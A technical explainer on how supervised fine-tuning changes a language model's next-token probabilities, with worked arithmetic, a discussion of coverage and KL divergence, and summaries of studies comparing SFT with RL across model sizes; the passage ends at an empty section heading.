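# When supervised fine-tuning works: changing a language model's next-token probabilities with good data

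## How supervised fine-tuning changes next-token probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on prompts paired with the responses its developers want, making those responses more probable. Developers use it to turn raw text predictors into assistants that answer questions, to set a tone or format, to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and to prepare them for later stages of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ren, 2025), describes the usual order of those stages, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. SFT comes first, then training a reward model to predict human preferences, then reinforcement learning against that reward model.

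Supervised fine-tuning can be written in one line of algebra, but its results vary widely. The same procedure can firmly establish a behaviour, leave the model's visible outputs unchanged, or spread the behaviour to prompts where nobody wanted it. Much of this variation follows from how a single update changes next-token probabilities, so this section works through the arithmetic step by step.

### Tokens, logits and training

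A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive, sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To generate text, the software draws a token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003.

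Pretraining sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. The starting model is the model just before the SFT being discussed, whether it is a base model or has already had further training. Each training example, called a demonstration, consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. One pass through all the demonstrations is an epoch, and the learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step.

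Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. The correction to a matrix $W$ is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Both methods minimize the same loss, but LoRA restricts the weight changes that training can make to lower it. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) trained GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights, for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 7.25 billion weights, for four epochs at a rate of 0.0001.

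In reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative, the model samples its own responses instead of copying demonstrations, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The update then makes the better responses more likely and, in most versions, the worse ones less likely. RL can therefore raise the probability only of responses the model already produces sometimes, whereas SFT can do so for a response the model would almost never have sampled.

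### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<l}$ is the part of the response before position $l$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write it in this summed form; training software usually divides by the number of tokens, and that average is the cross-entropy loss. A demonstrated token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.61. Variants of the loss give some tokens more weight than others, but this is the standard form.

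The sum includes only the response tokens. The model still reads the prompt, which affects every term, but the software masks the prompt tokens, leaving the model's errors in predicting them out of the loss. When the model is in use, someone else supplies the prompt, so learning to predict it helps little. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write users' questions, and in a data set of long prompts and short answers, errors on the prompts would make up most of the training signal.

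During training, the model predicts the token at position $l$ from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. This convention, called teacher forcing, lets the software score every position in one pass through the network. The drawback is that in use the model continues from its own tokens, which after a mistake may look unlike anything in the demonstrations.

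To see what the loss does to the logits, take a single position where the demonstrated token is $y$. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to a logit $z_k$ is $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ when $k$ is the demonstrated token and nothing otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

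with $t_k = 1$ for the demonstrated token and 0 for all the rest: predicted probability minus target. Gradient descent moves the other way. It raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and it lowers each rival's logit in proportion to the probability that rival currently has. As $p_y$ approaches 1 the gradient fades out, and a demonstration that the model already predicts well teaches it almost nothing.

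*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows that the SFT gradient equals the gradient of an RL update in which the demonstrated token earns a reward of $1/p_y$ and every other token earns zero. RL often penalizes specific bad tokens, but SFT lowers the probabilities of other tokens only because all the probabilities must sum to 1. A developer who wants to eliminate a particular output therefore has to demonstrate a different one in its place.

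### One update by hand

Suppose that at some position only four tokens matter, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. We treat the logits as parameters that can change independently and take one gradient step of size 1.

If the demonstration contains B, the gradient is 0.70 for A, −0.80 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.01 for D, so the step changes the four logits by −0.70, +0.80, −0.09 and −0.01. Adding $x$ to a logit multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by $e^x$. The new weights are 0.70 × 0.497 = 0.348 for A, 0.20 × 2.226 = 0.445 for B, 0.09 × 0.914 = 0.082 for C and 0.01 × 0.990 = 0.010 for D. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.885, gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a demonstration that contains D.

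| Token | Before | After one step towards B | After one step towards D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.393 | 0.560 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.503 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.043 |

One step on a demonstration of B makes B the most likely token. The same step on a demonstration of D quadruples D's probability but leaves the output of greedy decoding unchanged, although D's logit rises by more (0.99) than B's did (0.80). A's probability falls by 0.14 in that step, and about three quarters of this goes to B and C, which the demonstration did not contain. Further steps on the same demonstration raise D's probability to 0.15 after the second step and 0.36 after the third, when it overtakes A.

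The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 on B and from 4.61 to 3.14 on D, so it improves more on D, even though the model's first choice there doesn't change. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has changed. The wanted token's base rank, meaning its rank in the starting model's predictions at that position, is more informative. It is 2 for B and 4 for D. The gap in probability between the wanted token and the top token also matters.

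The example leaves out the most important feature of a real update, which is that training changes logits only by changing the network's weights, and the same weights produce the logits for every other position and text. The four logits therefore cannot each move exactly as the gradient specifies, and the step's effect on them carries over to some degree to other positions and texts.

### How one demonstration changes other answers

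Ren and Sutherland give an expression for that "elsewhere". Suppose the model takes one small step, with learning rate $\eta$, on an example $u$ with prompt $x_u$ and target $y_u$. Its log-probabilities on some other input $x_o$ then change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \; A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. $G$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus targets on the training example, and it determines the direction and size of the change in the logits. $K$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the model, and is the product of the gradients of their logits with respect to the weights. It is large when both inputs' logits depend on the same weights in the same way, so that the change carries over from one to the other, and small when they depend on different weights. $A$ normalises the result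 by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities at $x_o$, from each token's change, because only differences between logits affect probabilities.

In the table's step towards B, the logits of C and D fell, but their probabilities rose slightly because of the normalisation. The weighted average of the four logit changes was −0.34, mostly due to A, and any token whose logit fell by less than that gained probability. SFT therefore lowers the combined probability of the rival tokens, but not always the probability of each one.

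The formula is a first-order approximation. Its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it describes a single small step well, but a whole training run only to the extent that the similarities stay constant. Ren argues that only their ranking needs to stay roughly stable, and found that it did in a small classifier of handwritten digits after the messy early epochs. The same classifier shows spillover in a simple form. After one step on an image of a 4, the label "4" became more probable for other images of a 4 and for images of a 9, which looks similar, but its probability barely changed for images of a 0.

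For language models, the formula also sums over the token positions of the response, and similarity depends on both the prompt and the response text. Ren and Sutherland tested the formula's predictions on six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned on 5,000 preferred responses from one of two public dialogue data sets, and every 25 updates they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The log-probability of the demonstrated responses rose throughout. For paraphrases of them and for English sentences unrelated to the prompt, it rose at first and later fell. Similarity raised all of these early on, but as the gap on the demonstrations shrank, this effect weakened and the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 outweighed it. The log-probability of scrambled versions of the demonstrations, which don't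 resemble English text, fell from the start.

During fine-tuning, the model kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the correct answer to a different training question. The probability of this mismatched answer rose more slowly than that of the demonstrated answer and did not later decline. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may cause some hallucinations in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from another.

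They mostly judge similarity by the kind of text involved. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated $K$ itself in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90 percent of toxic prompts. Refusals also passed 20 percent on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For part of the training, the smallest model had around a 10 percent chance of refusing even a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms. The estimated similarity between toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts was high, and training hardly changed it.

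Lu and colleagues then trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently before applying the same refusal training, and the models over-refused less. This suggests that similarity is a cause of the spillover rather than merely correlated with it. The estimate is limited because it covers only the first token of the response and is based on 25 prompts of each kind.

### What the loss rewards in the long run

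Demonstrations can also conflict, with different tokens following the same context. Suppose a context occurs many times in the data and token $k$ follows it in a fraction $q_k$ of cases. The average gradient over those cases is $p_k - q_k$ for each token $k$, so it is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every token. Because the loss is convex in the logits, it is lowest at that point, where the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

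If 90 of 100 demonstrations answer a refund request by asking for the order number and 10 pay out at once, a model trained until the loss reaches its minimum will pay out at once a tenth of the time, rather than always asking for the order number. Minimising the loss therefore means reproducing a flaw that appears in 10 percent of the demonstrations at that same rate. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that recommend a user's next item, states as a lemma that, for any given context, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of what came next in the data.

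A standard identity, which *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses in one of its proofs, puts the same fact another way. Write $q$ for the distribution of the data and $p$ for that of the model. Then

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the data are, and training does not change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. In the refund example, the entropy is 0.33 if each policy begins with a different token, so a loss that settles near 0.33 at that position means the model's probabilities nearly match the data's.

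The result requires enough model capacity and enough data, and real fine-tuning lacks at least the data. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows that no finite set of logits reaches the minimum loss, because tokens that never follow a context would need a probability of exactly zero. A model can approach the minimum, provided it is flexible enough to meet certain conditions. Data are the tighter constraint. Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once in a training set, so the frequency to match is 1 for a single token, and reaching the minimum would mean memorising that token. When a fine-tuned model grants refunds a tenth of the time on requests it has never seen, it does so because the similarity term pools contexts that the network treats as alike.

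Rare responses are the first to lose probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two outcomes, one of them rare. If a response should appear 1 percent of the time, a set of 100 demonstrations has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of containing no examples of it. In that case, the lowest-loss model gives it zero probability.

Groot and colleagues tested frequency matching directly. They used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed each next word in 55 short passages, giving 2,687 contexts. They trained models on some passages and compared the models' next-word distributions with the human ones on others. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Training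 on all the human guesses for each context reduced Mistral-7B-Instruct's distance from 0.812 to 0.499. The distance between one half of the human guessers and the other was 0.443, though some of that is sampling noise because each half holds about 20 guesses per context. GPT-2 started closer to the human distribution and moved from 0.607 to 0.550.

In comparison runs, training Mistral on the passages as written, with one continuation per context, left its score almost unchanged, at 0.805. Training on only the most popular guess brought the score to 0.563. So frequencies did carry over to new passages, but at this scale the training data had to include several continuations of the same context. Mistral also became less accurate on factual questions with a single right answer.

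### KL divergence and two kinds of coverage

KL divergence also measures how much a tuned model differs from its starting model. In the four-token example, the new distribution's divergence from the old one is 0.24 after the step towards B and 0.06 after the step towards D, though the steps were the same size. The order of the two distributions matters. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to something the data contain, but penalises it much less for spreading some probability over things they lack. For whole responses, the divergence also tends to grow with length, as Chen and colleagues stress, so raw values are hard to compare between short and long answers.

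"Coverage" has two meanings in this field. One is data coverage, which is how far the demonstrations span the situations and solution methods that matter in use. Prompts that resemble the demonstrations are in-distribution, and prompts that differ from them in kind are out-of-distribution. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines data coverage exactly for artificial tasks built from interchangeable parts. If two fragments lead to the same output in the same surroundings in the training data, a learner can swap one for the other. A data set's coverage is the set of all inputs whose outputs the learner can infer through such swaps. The paper's idealised learner guesses on inputs outside that set. Real instructions lack this clean structure, so assessing data coverage for them takes judgement and testing.

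Model coverage is a property of a model: how much probability it already places on good responses. Chen and colleagues define it through a reference distribution $\pi$ that produces good responses and a model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N \right]$$

Coverage failure is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that it governs how well a developer does by sampling about $N$ responses and keeping the best. It can differ sharply from KL divergence. If the model gives zero probability to a response that occurs 1 percent of the time, the divergence is infinite but the coverage failure is only 1 percent. When Chen and colleagues trained models to reason over graphs, the divergence from the data kept improving during training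 while coverage at times got worse. With many samples per problem, coverage better predicted whether any of them contained a correct answer.

Either the demonstrations or the model's coverage can be good while the other is poor. If B and D in the table were the openings of two good responses, the starting model would begin with B in one sample out of five and with D in one out of a hundred. A developer could find this out before writing any demonstrations.

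## Finding out what the starting model can already produce

Before writing any demonstrations, a developer should measure how often the starting model already gives the wanted response. The most efficient order is to write the evaluation, try prompting, sample many responses, and then look up the rank and probability of the wanted tokens. If a prompt alone reliably produces the behaviour, fine-tuning may be unnecessary. If the behaviour turns up in one sample out of 500, training only has to make it more frequent. If it never turns up, the model has more to learn from the demonstrations, and the same data may help one model but not another.

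### Writing the evaluation first

An evaluation consists of prompts that stay out of the training data and a rule for scoring the responses. For example, the refund assistant's developer wants it to ask for the order number before anything else. The evaluation might contain 200 refund requests in customers' own words, and the rule might pass any first reply that asks for the number without promising money. Some requests should already include the number, to test whether the assistant asks for it again. A second set of prompts should be unrelated to refunds, to catch the kind of spillover that Lu and colleagues found with refusals.

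Writing the rule before reading any outputs keeps the developer from fitting it to what the model produces. Detecting smaller changes requires more prompts. With 200 prompts and one response to each, a pass rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a rise of three points after training could easily be chance.

Failed responses need to be read as well as counted, because a base model may work out the right answer and still fail by running on past it or by putting it in a form that the scoring software cannot parse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the base model InternLM2.5-20B on graduate-level science questions with four options each. (This is not the Ren who wrote the thesis on learning dynamics.) The model scored 20.9 percent, below the 25 percent that random guessing would average. Some of that shortfall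 probably came from unreadable or unfinished answers, which fine-tuning can repair without teaching any science.

### Prompting as the alternative

Base models tend to continue a bare question instead of answering it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method meant to fix this without changing any weights. URIAL puts a system prompt and three fixed examples of questions with answers before every query. The example answers all open by addressing the question, then list detailed points, and close with a summary and any safety warnings.

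Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions from nine existing data sets, rating each answer for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, strong base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with SFT and then RL from human feedback. Most of those ratings depend at least partly on presentation, so the result is better evidence that base models can write like a chat assistant than that they can solve hard problems with a single right answer.

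The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal on hard problems too. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, gave a Qwen3 model programming contest problems and asked for the answer to one specific case, which needs no code. The model got 23.8 percent right with the original contest wording, 34.4 percent with the background story removed, and 42.2 percent with the problems rewritten as everyday word problems. The contest wording led the model to start writing a program in 39 percent of its attempts, compared with under 1 percent for the word problems, and the attempts with code were less accurate.

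The best wording depended on how hard the problem was. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 13.0 percent with the contest wording to 40.6 percent with the recast version. On the easiest, the plain version without a story did best. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so it's worth trying several prompts that differ in structure as well as phrasing.

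A prompt's instructions take up room in the model's context, and the software has to process them with every request unless it caches a prefix that never changes. Fine-tuning is worth considering when the best prompt still fails too often, or when the developer wants the behaviour without a page of instructions. The fine-tuned model then has to beat the starting model's score with the best prompt. Comparing it only with the unprompted starting model overstates the benefit of training, because the difference includes gains that a prompt would have produced.

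### Sampling many times

If a good response has probability $p$ in each independent sample, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A response with probability 1 in 500 has an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and an 86 percent chance in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 1,500 samples. Reading twenty outputs without finding such a response is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce it.

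By the same formula, if $n$ samples contain no success, the probability of success could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. After a hundred failures it could be as high as 3 percent, and after a thousand, 0.3 percent. No number of failures shows that the probability is zero, but after enough of them the difference between zero and a very small probability doesn't matter in practice.

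When the starting model succeeds in only 1 in 500 attempts, RL rarely has a success to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. With their groups of eight, only 1.6 percent of groups would contain a success at that rate. In the other groups every response fails, so none scores above the average and the update has nothing to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore favored prompts on which the starting model got between one and seven of its eight attempts right. SFT can first make a rare response common enough for RL to reinforce.

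Sampling settings can hide rare responses. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. For the earlier four tokens, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the probability of D from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,400. With top-p at 0.7, the sampler keeps only A, so B never appears despite its probability of 0.20. To find out what a model can produce, a developer should therefore sample at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. Evaluations of the finished product should use the settings its users will get.

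### Looking up ranks and probabilities

Sampling measures how often the starting model produces a response, but it doesn't show where the model's output diverges from that response. To find this, the developer writes a good response, runs the model on the prompt and response together, and records the rank and probability of each response token given the tokens before it. One pass through the network gives all of these values, as in training.

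Suppose the wanted reply is "Could you send me your order number?" and the model gives "Could" a probability of 0.004 as the first token, making it the 30th most likely choice. Each of the seven tokens after it has a probability of 0.8. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.004 × 0.8⁷, or about 1 in 1,200. If training raised the probability of "Could" to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the reply would appear in about one sample out of ten. The demonstrations would only need to change the first token's probability, which the developer can easily confirm by writing "Could" for the model and letting it continue.

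If the low ranks had fallen on the length of the returns period or the name of a form, the model would lack a fact, which is a different problem for training. Since any single wording is only one of many acceptable replies, it helps to score several and look for the points where tokens rank low in all of them.

Lin and colleagues introduced base rank to study what training had changed in chat assistants. They had a tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and recorded the base model's rank for the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

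The paper's main example compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 queries. The base model's first choice matched 77.7 percent of the chat model's tokens, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The shifted tokens mostly conveyed style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". Words carrying the content of an answer were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model filled in the right dog breed once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The differences were largest at the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank that the base model gave to the chat model's tokens fell below 5.

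Llama-2's chat version was trained with RL as well as SFT, so those percentages don't isolate the effect of SFT. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-Instruct were tuned with SFT alone. When they were compared with their base models, Llama-2 and Mistral, the share of shifted tokens was similarly low, at 5 to 7 percent.

The method makes the two models look more similar than they are when each writes its own responses. At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's text so far, which it might almost never have written itself. A token can also rank first in both models with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other, and such differences multiply across a long response.

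### SFT shifts more tokens than RL

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on models they had trained with SFT and with GRPO. Their starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison covers a later round of training than Lin and colleagues studied.

| Training | Token ranked first by the starting model | Ranked second or third | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to its chat version (SFT, then RL) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
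| Instruction-tuned model, further SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model, further RL | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT left more than twenty times as many tokens outside the starting model's top three as RL did. The shifted tokens under SFT included many words from the wording of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Under RL, they were more often words used in calculating, such as "count" and "sum". However, the two runs differed in more than the method. SFT used about 114,000 examples and five times RL's learning rate, while RL ran for 190 steps with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

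SFT shifted more tokens than RL but improved scores less. On Qwen3-4B, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 64.2 to 65.0 after SFT and to 69.0 after RL. A model can shift many tokens by changing its phrasing without solving more problems.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole next-token distributions before and after RL, instead of ranks. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions after RL with a method that permits fairly large updates, and at more than 98 percent after RL with a more conservative method.

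Fine-tuning the same base model for five epochs on 42,000 examples of reasoning produced larger divergences than RL did, at more positions and throughout the response. It also more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, SFT changed the weights more than RL did. Relative to the size of the weights, the total change was 2.4 times as large for the 32-billion-weight model and 6.9 times as large for a 7-billion-weight one. This difference is expected because RL reinforces only tokens that the model itself sampled.

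Changing a small share of tokens can change a model's results substantially. Meng and colleagues let the base model write its own solutions, but where its distribution clearly differed from the RL-trained model's, they drew the token from the RL-trained model. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens, or 38 per response, raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 8 percent to over 25 percent, the level of the RL-trained model. In the reverse experiment, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the RL-trained model back down to 8 percent. These experiments tested only the effects of RL training, so they don't show which of the many tokens shifted by SFT are responsible for its effects.

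### Whether fine-tuning only changes style

A popular reading of Lin and colleagues' results depends on that inference. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 when they introduced LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues took their token measurements and the success of URIAL as direct evidence for the hypothesis.

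If the hypothesis were fully right, performance should level off once a model had learned the format. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) by training Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and scoring them on benchmarks with objective answers. Style leveled off after a handful of examples, but scores on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising with more data, roughly as a power of the number of examples. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from ratings of how good a chat answer seems, which can miss this improvement.

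Ren and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After SFT on about 20,000 worked solutions, a 14-billion-weight base model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 14.7 to 66.0 percent. This counts against the hypothesis unless "already there" covers anything with a probability above zero, in which case no experiment could. A defender relies on that broad meaning when answering that the base model was already right in about one sample out of seven, so the ability was there and training made it dependable.

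We can test the claim once we specify how many samples to draw from the starting model. A better prompt or a few examples can bring out an ability that shows up in one sample out of three, but an ability that shows up in one out of a million is absent for most practical purposes. The hypothesis holds up well for an assistant's tone and layout, but it underestimates what SFT adds to multi-step reasoning, at least when the starting model is strong enough.

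### Why average loss can mislead

Chen and colleagues' coverage measure includes the number of samples, $N$, explicitly. Coverage failure is the share of reference responses whose probability under the reference is at least $N$ times their probability under the model, and the coverage profile plots this share as $N$ grows. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same probability ratio. The profile therefore shows the ratio's full distribution, while KL divergence, and with it the cross-entropy loss, reflects only the average of its logarithm.

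Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in how often they produce good responses. In this invented example, the reference distribution contains only good responses. On every prompt, model A makes those responses 7.4 times too rare, a log ratio of 2. Model B matches the reference exactly on nine prompts out of ten, but on the tenth it makes good responses about 485 million times too rare, a log ratio of 20. Both have an average divergence of 2, so their average loss is the same. With one sample per prompt, A succeeds 14 percent of the time and B 90 percent. With 100 samples per prompt, A succeeds on practically every prompt, while B still fails on one in ten. A developer therefore can't use the average loss to decide which model to fine-tune or to find the prompts for which B needs demonstrations.

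Chen and colleagues prove that a low divergence does give some guarantee, namely

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

but the guarantee is loose. For both invented models at $N = 100$, it promises only that coverage failure is below 56 percent, when the true values are zero and 10 percent. It also weakens as responses get longer. In the graph-reasoning task that Chen and colleagues used as a test, the divergence of fully trained models grew in proportion to the length of the response, while their coverage did not get worse.

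A developer can't usually compute the profile, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the reference responses. But a developer can compare two candidate models by counting how many good responses held out from training one model makes at least $N$ times more probable than the other does. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues find the highest such count against it from any rival, then select the candidate for which this number is lowest. In their graph task, this method found checkpoints that did better with many samples than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. Their guarantee for the method holds even if no candidate matches the data exactly, but the method is promising rather than established because the experiments are small.

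When only the final answer matters, coverage of whole responses is stricter than necessary, because a model may give almost no probability to one particular solution and still reach the right answer by other routes. Chen and colleagues define a weaker version of coverage that uses only the probability of the answer, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. Sampling responses and checking their answers, as above, estimates this probability directly.

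### The same demonstrations in models of different sizes

Looking at the starting model matters because the same training can affect different models very differently. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same data with the same settings. Base models suit this comparison because they have had no earlier instruction tuning to complicate it.

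The data consisted of 20,480 mathematics problems sampled from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote several solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker discarded those with a wrong final answer. Ren and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem, choosing at random when there were several. Each solution contains a long reasoning trace, with false starts and checks, followed by a summary and the answer, and can be up to 16,384 tokens long. The checker tested only the final answer, so some traces may contain faulty steps.

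Ren and colleagues trained with the standard loss on the response tokens, using a batch size of 256 for eight epochs, or 640 steps. They raised the learning rate to 0.00005 over the first tenth of training, then lowered it along a cosine curve. In other parts of the study, they varied the data and the length of training.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and on things the data did not cover. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro tests reasoning across many academic subjects. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, such as limits on length or format. Other tests covered open-ended answers, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 32,768 tokens. For the smaller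 test sets, they averaged scores over several attempts per question, ten for AIME.

The 14B model ended with broad gains in these areas, and the 8B and 4B models improved less. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics, even late in training. The table gives scores in percent before and after training for the two larger Qwen models and for InternLM2.5-20B, which comes from a different developer.

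| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 → 95.1 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 53.7 → 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 → 66.0 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 1.7 → 16.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 → 55.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 17.6 → 26.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 → 63.3 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 20.9 → 41.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 → 74.4 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 34.3 → 61.5 |
| IFEval | 64.2 → 68.9 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 51.1 → 46.9 |

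InternLM is the largest of the three models but ended with the lowest score on every test. Ren and colleagues therefore treat capability as depending on what a model learned in pretraining as well as on its size. InternLM's large gains on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro call for some caution, because its starting score on GPQA-Diamond was below chance and part of the rise may come from answers that the software could not parse before.

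The smaller Qwen models also still wrote longer responses than the larger ones after extended training. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models copy the visible form of long reasoning without the habits that make it work, such as checking a result and abandoning a dead end. The lengths and scores fit that explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. All four models trained at the same learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others. The traces also came from a 32-billion-weight model, and they may have been less probable per token under the smallest model than under the largest. Measuring the base ranks of the traces' tokens in each starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

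The 8B and 14B models had similar scores before training but responded to it very differently. They were one point apart on MATH500 and less than three points apart on AIME, a difference of eight correct answers in 300 attempts. After training, they were 18 points apart on AIME, and the 14B model had gained 17.6 points in programming, compared with 1.9 for the 8B model. One average score in the target domain is therefore a poor predictor of what SFT will do. A trial run on part of the data is better evidence if it lasts long enough. A short trial could be misleading, because several scores outside mathematics in the same study fell before they rose.

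## Separating new behaviour from new facts

Some tokens in a demonstration show behaviour and others state facts. When a refund assistant replies, "You can return those boots within 45 days. Could you send me your order number?", the question is behaviour it should repeat with every customer. The 45-day limit is a fact about one shop. A starting model that has never seen the shop's policy may spread its probability for the number of days over 14, 30, 60 and 90.

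SFT still raises the probability of "45", which teaches the model the fact, at least for that prompt. Because other prompts use the same weights, the model also becomes more likely to name a definite number of days for products it knows nothing about, and less likely to open with "I'd need to check". A demonstration that states something the model doesn't know can therefore teach it to make claims it has no grounds for, as well as teaching it the fact.

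### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

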